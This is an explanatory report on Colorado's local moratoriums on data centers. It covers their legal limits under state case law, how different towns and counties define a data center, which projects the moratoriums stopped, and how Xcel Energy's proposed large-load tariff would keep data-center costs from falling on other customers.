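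The court considered three ways in which state law could override the moratorium. The first was an express ban on local rules, which the legislature had not enacted. The second was an implied ban, which would apply if the legislature had intended state law alone to govern the subject, but earlier cases had held that the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Act left local governments some control over land use. The third was an operational conflict, meaning that the local rule would materially impede the state's interest in practice. The court found such a conflict and ruled against Fort Collins.

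The Oil and Gas Conservation Act declared that each pool of oil or gas should be able to produce up to its maximum efficient rate, subject to the protection of health and the environment. A state commission had written detailed fracking rules. The moratorium stopped even companies that followed all those rules, and would have continued to do so until 2018.

Fort Collins replied that a temporary pause was different from a ban, and cited the Central City case. The court disagreed for two reasons. Fracking was already so common that stopping it disrupted the status quo, whereas Central City had paused new building in a new district. The court also considered a five-year moratorium "different in kind" from a brief "temporary time-out." It declined to say whether a much shorter fracking moratorium would have been lawful.

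The moratorium's length was only part of the problem. The court relied on a federal decision from New Jersey, *Claridge House One v. Borough of Verona* (1980), in which state law overrode a one-year moratorium on turning rental apartments into condominiums because the state had a program for allowing and regulating those conversions. Even a one-year moratorium can therefore be too long where the state has such a program.

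### The county pauses

Boulder County held its public hearing a month after its moratorium took effect. Pitkin County had similarly held its hearing four weeks after its moratorium began. Eid had objected to that gap, noting that Pitkin County's charter allowed it to pass emergency ordinances before a hearing. A county without such a charter could rely on section 30-28-121 for the first six months of a moratorium.

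Boulder County adopted its permanent rules within the stricter six-month limit. Someone could still object that Section 30-28-121 refers to a pending "zoning plan," while Boulder County was amending a code it already had. If a court agreed that an amendment did not qualify, the county would have had to rely on the Enabling Act and its July hearing.

Chaney reported Commissioner Medina's view that Archuleta County could pause for only six months at a time. That is correct only for a pause adopted without a public hearing. After *Droste*, the county could adopt a longer pause through a public hearing if it could show that the planning work needed the time.

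"At a time" also suggests that a board could keep renewing a six-month pause without ever holding a hearing. This reading is riskier because it would leave the words "in any event not to exceed six months" with little effect. Kiowa County's extension clause does not require a hearing, but any extension past October 9 would have been much safer with one.

In 2012 Boulder County's commissioners paused new applications for oil and gas development, and by March 2017 they had extended or reimposed the pause eight times, according to the State of Colorado's *The State's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2017). The state had sued the county and argued that the moratorium was contrary to the 2016 fracking decisions. That dispute, like the one in Fort Collins, was mainly about conflict with oil and gas law, but the county's pause is an example of what Eid had feared, a temporary moratorium that lasts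 for years.

Larimer County has also used repeated extensions, though for a much shorter total. The commissioners considered both extensions at land use hearings, according to the county's project page. Each step would fit within six months, but together they would last almost 13 months, so the county needs the broader authority recognized in *Droste*.

Larimer County's thirteen-month moratorium is about three months longer than the Pitkin County pause the court approved. It is also slightly over one year, and the US Supreme Court has suggested viewing moratoriums longer than that with more skepticism. Larimer County still has a fairly strong position because it held hearings, set an end date each time and had no definition of a data center when it started. Slow progress alone should not hurt it, since the court approved Pitkin County's pause even though the county expected to finish in 60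 days and took ten months. There are also few obvious candidates for a compensation claim, because no one had filed a site application early in the process. A third extension would be harder to defend if the draft rules were still unfinished.

Jefferson County's moratorium lasts ten months, the same length as the one in *Droste*. Wilson described the May vote as extending an earlier pause. If it did, the total is longer.

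### Eighteen months in Broomfield and Woodland Park

Section 30-28-121 covers boards of county commissioners and unincorporated land, so its six-month limit does not apply to city councils. Broomfield and Woodland Park therefore did not need special permission for moratoriums longer than six months. Broomfield is both a city and a county, but its council governs land inside the city's limits.

Broomfield's 18-month moratorium is much longer than the ten months that Colorado courts accepted in both *Droste* and the Central City case, and a court might ask why the work takes so long. Broomfield can answer that it was allowing for possible state rules in 2027. A court could accept that as a planning reason, but waiting for the legislature is a weaker justification than doing a study because the legislature may again pass nothing. Under the takings cases, a court would examine an 18-month moratorium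 more closely, but 18 months is far less than the 32 months at Lake Tahoe.

Alma's two-year pause is longer, but the trustees explained it in the ordinance in terms that courts have used. They said they wanted to preserve the status quo while they studied the effects and considered rules. They were also unsure whether a data center already qualified as "utility infrastructure" or a research facility in the town's light industrial zone. They can end the pause early. The main question in a lawsuit would be whether a small town needs two years to resolve these issues.

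### Lochbuie's five years

Lochbuie's moratorium is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge because it lasts five years. The obvious precedent is the Fort Collins case, in which the Colorado Supreme Court refused to treat a five-year fracking moratorium as a temporary pause, even though the city had a stated plan to study the effects of fracking. Public support would not help Lochbuie much. Jeffrey recalls that the meeting on the proposal drew the largest crowd the mayor had ever seen and that most of the crowd favored the pause, but Fort Collins voters had approved their moratorium in an election and the court still ruled against it.

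The precedent may not decide the matter, however, because Fort Collins lost on the ground that its moratorium conflicted with the state's oil and gas law, and Colorado has no comparable statute for data centers. No state law declares that the industry should grow as far as it efficiently can, and no state commission issues detailed rules for building data centers. The legislature rejected both of its 2026 data center bills. Without a state program for the moratorium to obstruct, a preemption claim has little basis. The point about the status quo is also weaker, since fracking was used in virtually all of Colorado's oil and gas wells, while the state has only about 60 data centers.

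A developer challenging the five-year pause would probably have a stronger argument under *Droste*, which allowed a pause of reasonable length to prepare a plan. Five years is six times as long as Pitkin County's pause. In October, neighboring Brighton moved toward a one-year pause, according to Jeffrey. The mayor's main argument is about water, which makes five years harder to defend as planning time, because a lasting shortage would justify a permanent limit more easily than five years of study.

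But a developer might gain very little by winning that argument. The Enabling Act lets local governments regulate land use according to its impact, so Lochbuie could try to replace the moratorium with a permanent limit, as Boulder County did. The developer would then have to challenge that limit separately. A claim for compensation might be more useful, because five years is 28 months longer than the Lake Tahoe pause and a court could well consider it an extraordinary delay. The owner would still have to prove a serious loss.

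The answer could also change before the moratorium ends in 2031. *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (Slevin, 2026) reports that legislators expect to consider proposals ranging from a statewide moratorium to tax incentives in January 2027. If the legislature created a state system for approving data centers, Lochbuie's position would be much more like Fort Collins's. If it instead confirmed local control over siting, as the failed Senate Bill 102 mostly would have, Lochbuie would be safer from preemption.

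### Lawsuits so far

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no lawsuit against a Colorado data center moratorium, although they could have missed a recent or little-noticed filing. Developers have sued in several other states, and a Colorado case might raise similar arguments.

Some lawsuits challenge a local government's power to adopt a moratorium at all. In Minnesota, a data center owner sued the city of Eagan in June over a one-year moratorium, arguing that the city had no authority to adopt it and asking for $50,000, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after a federal lawsuit and adopted an approval process instead. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) cites the repeal as support for the claim that Texas counties lack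 broad power to halt projects. This argument would be harder in Colorado because *Droste* recognized a county's power to adopt a moratorium.

A developer with an advanced project might instead claim a vested right, which protects its ability to build under the rules in force when the government approved the project. A North Carolina company says it had such rights and had invested $11 million before Chatham County adopted a 12-month moratorium that blocked its planned 750 MW data center. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the land was already zoned for heavy industry.

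Other developers have sued in federal court, claiming that moratoriums single them out and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company may sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

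## What the pauses cover and which projects they stopped

Which projects a moratorium stops depends on how it defines a data center and what it exempts. Phillips County's definition has no minimum size, while Broomfield's pause covers only data centers of 10 MW or more. Moratoriums halt applications, so they generally don't affect data centers that already operate or have their permits. The clearest case of a stopped project in Colorado is the second and third buildings of CoreSite's campus in north Denver. Some counties adopted their pauses before anyone had applied to build a data center.

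### How the definitions differ

Phillips County's *Resolution No. 2026-02-27-01* (2026) defines a data center facility as buildings or structures "specifically designed or modified" to house networked computers and data-processing equipment. It also covers the power and cooling equipment and the connecting lines. Kiowa County's *Resolution No. 2026-4* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word. Neither county set a minimum size.

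Prowers County's unsigned resolution went further, halting applications for "data center projects" without defining them. Rio Grande County, in the San Luis Valley, adopted a broad one-year moratorium on August 5 because its code had no language on data centers. *Rio Grande commissioners say no for now to data centers* (Woods, 2026) reports that the commissioners also prohibited large-scale and hyperscale data centers in a separate resolution, using the Colorado Municipal League's definitions. Small projects there must wait for new rules, and large ones cannot be approved unless the county lifts the ban. At least ten Colorado counties, including Rio Grande, have adopted moratoriums.

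Denver's moratorium covers permits and site development plans whose "proposed primary use" is a data center, The Gazette reported. It excludes facilities used mainly for communications or telecommunications (Oladimeji, 2026, *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*).

Larimer County says it will not accept applications for large-scale data processing or networking equipment or for "industrial-scale computing," but it gives no number for either scale. On the page about its draft regulations, the county describes a moratorium on "any data center application or development." A company planning a 500 kW data center could conclude from the first description that it may apply and from the second that it may not.

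Three local governments set a minimum size based on electricity demand. Broomfield's definition requires a projected load of at least 10 MW and one or more buildings used mainly to deliver IT services, according to Hoodline's *Broomfield Slams Brakes On Mega Data Centers* (2026). Denver7 reported that city officials chose 10 MW because it is half the design capacity of Broomfield's largest data center and because they thought any site that size could affect the environment and energy use.

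On October 20, the city council of Fort Lupton, in Weld County, approved on first reading an ordinance that would pause applications for data centers of 5 MW or more. According to The NoCo Herald's *Fort Lupton advances pause on 5-megawatt-plus data-center applications* (2026), the ordinance would also halt pre-application meetings, so developers could not begin informal talks with planners.

Town of Alma's *Ordinance No. 2026-11* (2026) applies to data centers of 250 kW or more, one-fortieth of Broomfield's threshold. Alma counts all the electricity a data center needs, including for cooling and lighting, whether it comes from a utility, on-site generators or batteries. Without that clause, a developer could build a private gas plant and argue that the data center drew almost nothing from the grid.

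Limits on total electricity are not directly comparable with limits on IT load, the power that the computers alone draw. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the electricity, a 250 kW data center would have an IT load of 200 kW, still four times the 50 kW that Boulder County's permanent rules allow.

### Three hard cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to three projects: a supermarket's server room, a new 20 MW data center, and a campus of three 4 MW buildings whose developer seeks approval for each one separately. The results for Kiowa County assume that its resolution applies there, despite the copying error.

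| Place | Supermarket server room | New 20 MW data center | Three 4 MW buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Kiowa counties | Probably exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Prowers County (unsigned copy) | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Denver | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Larimer County | Probably exempt | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Broomfield | Exempt | Covered | Probably covered |
| Fort Lupton (first reading) | Exempt | Covered | Probably covered after the first building |
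| Alma | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

A Woodland Park council member gave the server room as an example when warning against too broad a definition. The wording in Phillips and Kiowa counties comes closest to that mistake. A supermarket as a whole is hardly a data center, because the building is for selling groceries. But an owner who converts a stockroom and adds cooling for servers has modified part of a building to house networked computers, and neither resolution exempts small or secondary uses. Planners would probably approve the stockroom anyway. A rural phone company would have more trouble getting approval for a separate server hut, because the hut would fit the definition however small it was.

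Alma's trustees excluded servers that are "accessory and incidental" to another main use of the property. But their definition includes part of a building, so an owner who leased a hall full of servers to outside customers could not easily call it incidental to the shops next door.

Denver's primary-use test also protects the supermarket, but it may be harder to apply to other shared buildings. Only five of the 46 data centers the city's planning department counted early in the year took up entire buildings, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). If a company leases two floors of an office tower for servers, a planner could treat data processing as the primary use of those floors or as a minor use of the tower. The telecommunications exclusion could cause similar arguments, since some buildings house both network equipment and rented servers. Alma's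 definition, by contrast, expressly includes telecommunications equipment.

Denver7 reported that Broomfield's largest data center has a design capacity of 20 MW but currently uses 6.3 MW, and Denver7's *Broomfield City Council considers temporary ban on new data center development* identifies it as Chase's. A developer proposing an identical building could argue that its load would stay below Broomfield's 10 MW threshold for years. Broomfield could reasonably respond that "projected load" means design capacity, because it derived the threshold from the Chase building's design capacity. Alma's ordinance avoids this dispute by covering data centers designed, built or operated to use 250 kW or more.

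Broomfield's moratorium covers new and expanded data centers, but the city still accepts applications for minor changes that do not expand an existing one. So Chase could probably triple its electricity use, up to the building's design capacity, without filing an application that the moratorium blocks.

A developer gains nothing by dividing a campus into phases if the moratorium has no minimum size. In Broomfield, the phrase "one or more buildings" suggests that three 4 MW buildings on one campus would count as a single 12 MW facility. In Fort Lupton, the first 4 MW building could go ahead, but the second would expand the data center to 8 MW. If a developer argued that the threshold applies only to the added 4 MW, the city would have good reason to reject that reading because it would make the limit on expansions easy to avoid.

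The hardest version of this case would involve separate companies on neighboring lots. Senate Bill 102, the failed state bill on large data centers, would have partly addressed this with a second threshold for groups of data centers. Alma's moratorium covers a "group of buildings" but does not address separate ownership.

### Existing, approved and already zoned projects

Exempting approved projects avoids disputes over vested rights, but governments differ in how far along a project must be to qualify. Denver's moratorium does not affect data centers that had permits before May 2026, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*. An owner who had suitable industrial land but no permit by then has to wait.

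Jefferson County exempts some owners at an earlier stage. Denver7's *Jefferson County imposes temporary moratorium on development of new data centers* (2026) reported that the moratorium covers applications to develop data centers or rezone land for them, but excludes land that a Planned Development already specifically zones for data centers. A Planned Development is a set of zoning rules written for one tract. An owner whose tract is zoned this way can apply during the moratorium, even if the county has never reviewed a building plan.

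The word "specifically" could matter in Jefferson County because the closest definition to "data center" in its zoning policy is almost 50 years old. An old Planned Development might allow computer operations under an outdated name, and county staff would have to decide whether that was specific enough.

Spending money on a project does not by itself exempt it from a pause. At the Fort Lupton meeting, a resident said their group had bought a site and filed costly applications with United Power, the local electric cooperative. The resident thought a 90-day pause would probably do little harm, but a longer one would affect the group's deposits with United Power and its talks with data center companies. An application to a utility is not a land use approval, so the group would probably have to wait if the council adopted the ordinance on second reading. City staff said they wanted guidance on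 where data centers should go and were not trying to stop them.

### CoreSite in Elyria-Swansea

CoreSite, a Denver company that rents data center space to other businesses, is developing a former concrete plant site at 49th Avenue and Race Street. *Denver DE3*, CoreSite's sheet for prospective customers, describes a campus of three buildings with about 590,000 square feet and 60 megawatts (MW) of "critical" power, meaning power available to the computers. The first building, DE3, has about 170,000 square feet and 18 MW. The Colorado Sun's figure of 65 to 75 MW for the finished campus is consistent with the sheet's 60 MW if it includes cooling and other overhead.

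The company asked the city for tax breaks in October 2024. Council president Amanda Sandoval later said the request was for $9 million and that she regretted not stopping the project then. Axios reported that the city approved the first phase as a "wholesale trade or storage" facility. Council member Kevin Flynn thought that category did not really describe the building.

Council member Darrell Watson, who represents the area, also said CoreSite did not need to hold community meetings or win a council vote because Denver's industrial zoning allowed the data center by right. He noted that the city's industrial areas are mostly in communities of color such as Globeville and Elyria-Swansea. According to Axios, the data center's neighborhood has a long history of environmentally destructive projects nearby.

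Residents had been fighting the data center for about a year when the council voted. Hundreds attended a meeting about it on February 24, but CoreSite sent nobody. Alfonso Espino, an organizer with the neighborhood's coalition, called the company's absence "a really big slap in the face." Company spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski said CoreSite had stayed away because it was concerned for its staff's safety, and that it wanted to negotiate a binding agreement with residents. She also said its facilities support applications such as voice assistants and navigation and do not train AI models.

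CoreSite cites an estimate by the city's economic development office that the building will generate more than $200 million in local sales and use taxes over 20 years, plus $5.5 million a year in property taxes. The company expects the building to use an average of 115,000 gallons of water a day.

The moratorium Denver's council passed on May 18 did not stop the first building on CoreSite's campus. City leaders cited the approvals CoreSite already had and the state of construction, according to Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction*. But the company had no permits for the other two buildings, and *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the moratorium blocks them. Those two buildings account for 42 of the campus's planned 60 MW, or about 70 percent.

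In March, a city planning spokesperson had told Axios that the moratorium would not stop the later phases but would make them follow any new rules. The two accounts mostly differ about timing. CoreSite cannot get permits for the buildings while the moratorium is in force, and afterward it will have to meet whatever rules the city has adopted. The length of any delay depends on when the company meant to start. If it had not planned to apply before May 2027, the moratorium has so far made its plans less certain but had little other effect.

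A company spokesperson said after the vote that the moratorium was "not about CoreSite." That is true of the first building, but news reports on the vote name no other halted project. The industry tracker Baxtel describes much of the new development in the Denver market as frozen. Some of that may be plans that companies have not made public.

By late August the first building was nearly complete, Denver7 reported in *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*. Espino wanted the city's working group to start with recommendations for that building instead of dealing only with future ones. Watson said CoreSite would have to follow the new regulations too. A noise limit on all industrial buildings could cover DE3, but a rule about where data centers may go would come too late to move it.

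The later buildings are less certain to go ahead. Mayor Mike Johnston told Denver7 that the city could extend the moratorium, severely restrict new data centers or ban them, so CoreSite may end up with one building on a campus it designed for three.

### Pauses without a known application

Larimer County's moratorium is not known to have stopped any project. In October, the county's project page still listed no application for a specific site, according to The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County data-center moratorium* (2026). The moratorium may have discouraged companies from looking at land in the county, but there would be no public record of that.

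The largest known potential project was in Logan County, the request for nearly 2,000 MW, but *Colorado Moratoria* does not list an application. It may be the same project as the $15 billion proposal that officials still expected after the pause, according to the Pagosa Daily Post. If so, the moratorium did not drive the developer away, and it gave the county time to adopt rules before a proposal arrived.

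Some of Colorado's moratoriums were more a precaution than a way to stop particular buildings. They put little burden on landowners because they delayed nobody who had an application. Denver acted after construction had begun on its most disputed data center, so its moratorium could stop only the rest of the campus.

### Global AI near Windsor

Weld County did not adopt a moratorium, but it ordered a data center developer to stop work. Global AI, a New York company, bought the former Carestream Health property southeast of Windsor in November 2025 and applied for a data center permit in spring 2026. KUNC's *Weld County is embracing the AI data center boom* (2026) contrasted the county's approach with the pauses in neighboring places such as Larimer County and quoted Commissioner James on the technology's value to medicine and public safety.

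Global AI began work before it had the new permit. The property was already an industrial site with an approved site plan and building permits, and county planning manager Angela Snyder said an owner is "allowed to do a lot on a building you already have." The county still issued many stop-work orders, according to The Collegian, the student newspaper at Colorado State University. Heltzell (2026) reported in *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site* that in early August, county inspectors were preparing to check whether the company had corrected several building code violations. Later that month, Global AI dropped its plan to appeal the citations and agreed to fix the problems, according to *GlobalAI drops Weld appeal, will work to cure violations* (Heltzell, 2026).

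County commissioners approved the project 5 to 0 on September 9 (Wilson, 2026, *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center*). Most speakers at the daylong hearing opposed it. The approval covers 41 acres and an initial 27.5 MW, but Global AI plans eventually to reach as much as 1,000 MW, according to Woodruff (2026, *Weld County Citizens Collecting Signatures to Block Data Center*).

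Weld County addressed the phasing problem by limiting its permit to the current proposal. Later phases will need further county review, according to Direct Message News' *Weld County, Colorado just approved what would be the state's largest AI* (2026). The commissioners also required a closed-loop cooling system, a plan for dismantling the data center and a bond to pay for the dismantling. The company has promised 200 long-term jobs, but the county expects the first phase to employ about 20 people.

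The permit did not settle who would supply the water. The day before the vote, Greeley's council had approved an agreement giving the city and Global AI 18 months to negotiate annexation and a long-term supply. Windsor also offered water, but only if the company agreed to annexation there. Whichever city annexed the land would control its zoning.

At the end of September, an opposition group called Protect Our Water and Energy Resources (POWER) began circulating two petitions. One would put the commissioners' approval to a referendum. The other would prohibit the county from letting anyone occupy a new data center without voter approval. Each petition needed 9,103 signatures within 45 days, or by mid-November. It is unclear whether the group collected enough.

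The second petition would go further than most of the moratoriums. It has no end date and would require an election on every data center in the county's jurisdiction, regardless of size.

The owner of the industrial park next door to Global AI's project also sued the commissioners over its approval, alleging that they had manipulated county rules, ignored construction violations and improperly helped the developer (Dunn, 2026, *Landowner alleges Weld County commissioners bent rules for data center project*). These are one side's allegations in a dispute between neighboring landowners.

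*GlobalAI buys Windsor land for $62M as Broe ends data-center opposition* (Heltzell, 2026) reported on December 1 that entities associated with Global AI had paid $62 million, or about $144,000 an acre, for 431 acres near the site. The seller was Broe, one of the project's most prominent opponents, which ended its opposition. If Broe or one of its affiliates filed the lawsuit, the sale probably ends that too. Residents' objections about water, power and noise would remain. The additional land could give Global AI room for later phases.

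### Projects elsewhere

In the San Luis Valley, Alamosa County was still reviewing a small data center in early August and had not signaled that it would adopt a moratorium. Strata Inc. had proposed the project, which would use closed-loop cooling. Neighboring Rio Grande County adopted its moratorium and its ban on large data centers that same week. The city of Alamosa was also due to consider a temporary moratorium, but only on large battery storage systems and "large load" data centers. A small project like Strata's might be exempt even inside the city limits, depending on how the city defined "large load."

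In Colorado Springs, a California-based AI company wants to build Project Taurus, a data center of about 50 MW. The city had no moratorium to delay the project, but opponents used the ordinary approval process to appeal its preliminary approval. Wilson reported on August 10 that the project was headed for a final council vote, which was due in the fall.

At 50 MW, Taurus would be smaller than the finished CoreSite campus but almost three times the size of CoreSite's first building. The city also owns its electric utility, so besides zoning, it controls electric rates and decisions about serving large customers.

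QTS was expanding its Aurora campus in August, more than three months before the city adopted its moratorium. If Aurora exempts construction that already has permits, as Denver did, the expansion can continue. Any buildings without permits would be in the same position as CoreSite's second and third buildings.

Construction also continued in Parker, southeast of Denver, where Douglas County in August approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center. The rebate is about twice the $9 million incentive CoreSite requested in Denver. The project is probably the 22.5 MW data center Flexential is building there. Telecompaper's *Flexential secures USD 800 mln facility* reports that the company obtained an $800 million credit facility to pay for more than 130 MW of new capacity across four US markets, including Parker.

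## Electricity: how much, and who pays

Colorado officials who voted for moratoriums wanted to know whether the grid could supply new data centers, whether other customers would pay for the equipment, and how the added demand would fit the state's clean energy targets. Local governments can settle few of these questions through zoning. The answers depend largely on the state Public Utilities Commission, which as of early December 2026 had not ruled on the terms that Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, had proposed for very large customers.

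### Demand and supply

Berkeley Lab researchers estimate that data centers used about 5 percent of US electricity in 2024 and could use up to 15 percent by 2030. *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a position paper from the Colorado Renewable Energy Society, an advocacy group, cites these estimates. The lab's earlier estimate for 2023 was 4.4 percent.

Xcel serves about 65 percent of Colorado's electric customers, and demand on its Colorado system peaks at about 8,600 MW in summer. In April, The Colorado Sun reported that Xcel expected to need 950 MW of new generation, about 11 percent of that peak, over five years to serve large customers such as data centers. These customers would account for two-thirds of its new demand. Electric vehicles, electric heating and the electrification of oil and gas fields are also adding to demand, which had hardly grown for decades.

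The forecast is uncertain because developers request power they may never use. Over six months in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests for a total of 4,000 MW, nearly half of Xcel's peak. More than a dozen new prospects asked for 3,500 MW. Vilonen and colleagues note that a developer can submit proposals to several utilities at once in search of the lowest cost, so adding up the requests would overstate demand.

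In its latest resource plan, Xcel sought approval for up to 14,000 MW of new power plants at a cost of $22 billion. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission approved about 6,000 MW in November 2025 because it worried that Xcel might overbuild. The commission's *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025) says a large customer must now sign a contract before Xcel can include its demand in the forecast. Xcel wanted this requirement to start at 100 MW, but the commission chose 50 MW.

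Electricity supply is tight in the short term. Xcel wanted to spend more than $77 million to shore up its generating capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Best 2026, *Xcel Energy's worries about short-term resource adequacy*). The utility has also fallen behind on connection requests from large customers, according to RTO Insider. CRES reports that a $500 million Coca-Cola bottling plant near Denver's airport fell through after Xcel could not commit to supplying it. About 4,500 MW of Colorado coal plants are due to close around the end of the decade.

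CRES argues that this shortage, more than the lack of tax breaks, explains why Colorado has so few very large data centers. The group opposes the tax breaks, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but the cancelled bottling plant suggests that power is a real constraint.

### How many homes is a megawatt?

Officials often express megawatts as a number of homes, and their figures differ greatly. Boulder County equated 75 kW with 2.5 homes, but it seems to have confused kilowatts with kilowatt-hours by dividing 75 by the 30 kWh a household might use in a day. Running continuously, a 75 kW load uses 1,800 kWh a day, as much as 60 such homes and 24 times the county's figure.

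By the same calculation, the 50 kW limit the county later adopted is equivalent to the electricity demand of 40 homes. The first building on CoreSite's Denver campus has 360 times that capacity.

Bryan's *Longmont bans hyperscale data centers amid concerns about energy and water use* reports that city staff said 100 MW could power 10,000 to 30,000 homes "on a hot summer day," or 3.3 to 10 kW per home. Vilonen and colleagues, using a national report, equate 1,000 MW with about 750,000 homes, or about 1.33 kW per home. At that rate, 100 MW would power about 75,000 homes.

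Much of the gap comes from the difference between peak and average demand. A home may draw several kilowatts on a hot afternoon, with the air conditioner and other appliances running, but far less overnight or in mild weather. A data center's demand is much steadier. Longmont's comparison helps show whether the grid could meet demand on the hottest day of the year, while the legislative memo's ratio is a better guide to total electricity use.

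The table applies each assumption to both projects. The last row uses the Federation of American Scientists' Colorado average of 8,302 kWh a year.

| Assumption | Power per home | Homes equal to 75 kW | Homes equal to 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longmont staff, high end | 10 kW | 8 | 10,000 |
| Longmont staff, low end | 3.3 kW | 23 | 30,000 |
| Vilonen and colleagues | 1.33 kW | 56 | 75,000 |
| Boulder County, 30 kWh a day | 1.25 kW | 60 | 80,000 |
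| Colorado average | 0.95 kW | 79 | 106,000 |

Peak demand cannot explain Boulder County's figure. For 75 kW to equal 2.5 homes, each home would have to draw 30 kW, three times the highest figure from Longmont. Longmont's highest figure also looks too high to be an average across thousands of homes, because households rarely all run their largest appliances at once.

Comparisons with businesses can be just as confusing. Larimer County, using figures from the city of Loveland, equates 1 MW with one grocery store and 10 MW with 50 retail supercenters, which would mean that a supercenter uses only a fifth as much power as a grocery store. Walmart's actual consumption is a better guide. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) puts it at about 150 million kWh a year for 53 stores and related facilities in Xcel's territory, a combined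 average of 17 MW. A data center running steadily at 50 MW would use 438 million kWh a year, nearly three times as much.

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A utility that takes on a very large customer may have to build a substation, transmission lines or a power plant. Regulators generally let the utility recover the cost, plus a return on its investment, through the rates it charges. Those rates apply to groups of customers, such as households or small businesses, so many customers can end up paying costs that one customer caused.

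Suppose Xcel built a power plant for one data center and needed to recover $60 million a year. If the data center paid the full amount, nobody else's bill would rise. If it paid only half, other customers would owe the remaining $30 million, or about $19 each per year if divided equally among Xcel's 1.6 million customers. If the data center never opened, they would each owe about $38 a year.

A shortfall can also arise when a data center closes after a few years or uses less electricity than its developer predicted. Vilonen and colleagues warn that utilities often negotiate confidential rates with data centers, and that these rates may not cover the cost of serving them.

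Even if a data center pays for its own equipment, other customers' prices can rise when demand grows faster than supply. This has happened in PJM Interconnection's grid region, which covers parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Utilities there pay power plants to be available in future years, at prices set by auction. The region's independent market monitor called data center growth the primary reason for the recent high prices. Xcel's Colorado customers do not depend on that auction, so a shortage would affect them mainly through the cost of new plants and purchased power.

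A large customer can also lower other customers' bills if the utility has spare capacity, because the new customer helps pay for equipment that already exists. The San Luis Valley's electric cooperative was hoping for this. Xcel is short of capacity, so it has less reason to expect the same benefit.

Electricity bills were already contentious before Xcel proposed terms for data centers. In November 2025, Xcel had asked for a general rate increase of $356 million a year, which would add about $9.94 a month to the average household bill, according to Colorado's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*.

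### Xcel's proposed tariff

Unlike a private contract, a large-load tariff is a published, standard set of prices and contract terms for a utility's biggest new customers. In April, The Colorado Sun reported that state regulators had approved 29 such tariffs in 2025 and that another 77 were pending across 36 states. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) described Berkeley Lab research that found a sharp increase since early 2025. A ramp schedule sets out how quickly a customer's demand will grow to its full size, so that the utility does not build too early.

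Xcel filed its proposed tariff on April 2, after the commission ordered it to write one. The tariff would apply to customers needing 50 MW or more and might also apply to new customers needing 20 to 50 MW.

Several of the terms are meant to discourage speculative projects. A developer would have to show that it controls its site and spend about $600,000 up front on a $120,000 deposit and engineering studies. It would also have to sign connection and service agreements before Xcel could plan for its demand.

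The data center would then pay for all the new generation it needed and for the lines connecting it to the grid. If an upgrade also served other customers, the data center would pay a share of the cost through a monthly fee. CRES reports that QTS has already paid Xcel $28.1 million for a 1.5-mile line to its Aurora campus, where the first building is rated at 177 MW.

To deal with data centers that close early or use less power than planned, Xcel proposed a 15-year contract under which the customer would have to pay for at least 80 percent of the power it signed up for. A company that contracted for 100 MW and used only 50 MW would still pay for 80 MW. If it left early, it would owe the minimum bill for every month left on the contract. If that bill were $1 million a month, a company leaving after five years would owe $120 million.

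That protection depends on the company's ability to pay. The security deposit would cover only six months of operations, so if the same company went bankrupt after five years, Xcel might recover only a small part of the $120 million. Power plants and transmission lines often last longer than 15 years. If a data center left when its contract ended, Xcel would have to find another customer for the capacity or recover the remaining cost from everyone else.

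Consumer advocates responded fairly well to Xcel's proposal. Joseph Pereira, director of the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called it a good framework for protecting other customers. Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG considered it a good first step and wanted the commission to "check Xcel's math." The Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate wanted stronger protections for customers and for the state's emissions targets.

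Montalbano made the opposite objection in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*, written for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank. If the terms were too restrictive, Montalbano warned, data centers would bypass the grid and other customers could pay more. That concern is reasonable when a data center would have covered its own costs and helped pay for existing equipment, but it is a much weaker argument for accepting data centers that might leave other customers to pay their costs.

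The tariff would not cover every large data center in Colorado. Global AI's site near Windsor gets its power from a rural cooperative, and Colorado Springs' own utility would serve Project Taurus. CoreSite's campus is in Xcel's territory and would exceed 50 MW when complete, but its first building has only 18 MW for computers. If Xcel treated each building as a separate customer, a company could stay below the threshold by building in phases. *Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez* supported a separate tariff but asked the commission for eligibility rules that would be "difficult to circumvent."

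### The case before the commission

The commission suspended the tariff for 120 days at the end of April to examine its terms. In June it admitted 18 outside parties to the case, alongside its own staff, the consumer advocate and the Colorado Energy Office. The outside parties include Google, Walmart, the Data Center Coalition, the cities of Denver and Boulder, environmental groups, and Energy Outreach Colorado, which helps low-income households pay their energy bills.

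Some of Xcel's largest existing customers, like household advocates, worry about paying for data centers. Climax Molybdenum, which runs two mines in the mountains, told the commission that the tariff could shift costs onto it. Black Hills Energy, which serves the Pueblo area, expected the tariff's terms to influence where large customers locate and thought the commission might later apply similar terms to Black Hills. The Southwest Energy Efficiency Project and Rewiring America intervened to seek protections for households after the legislature failed to act, according to Earthjustice's *Public Interest Groups Seek Intervention in Xcel Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*.

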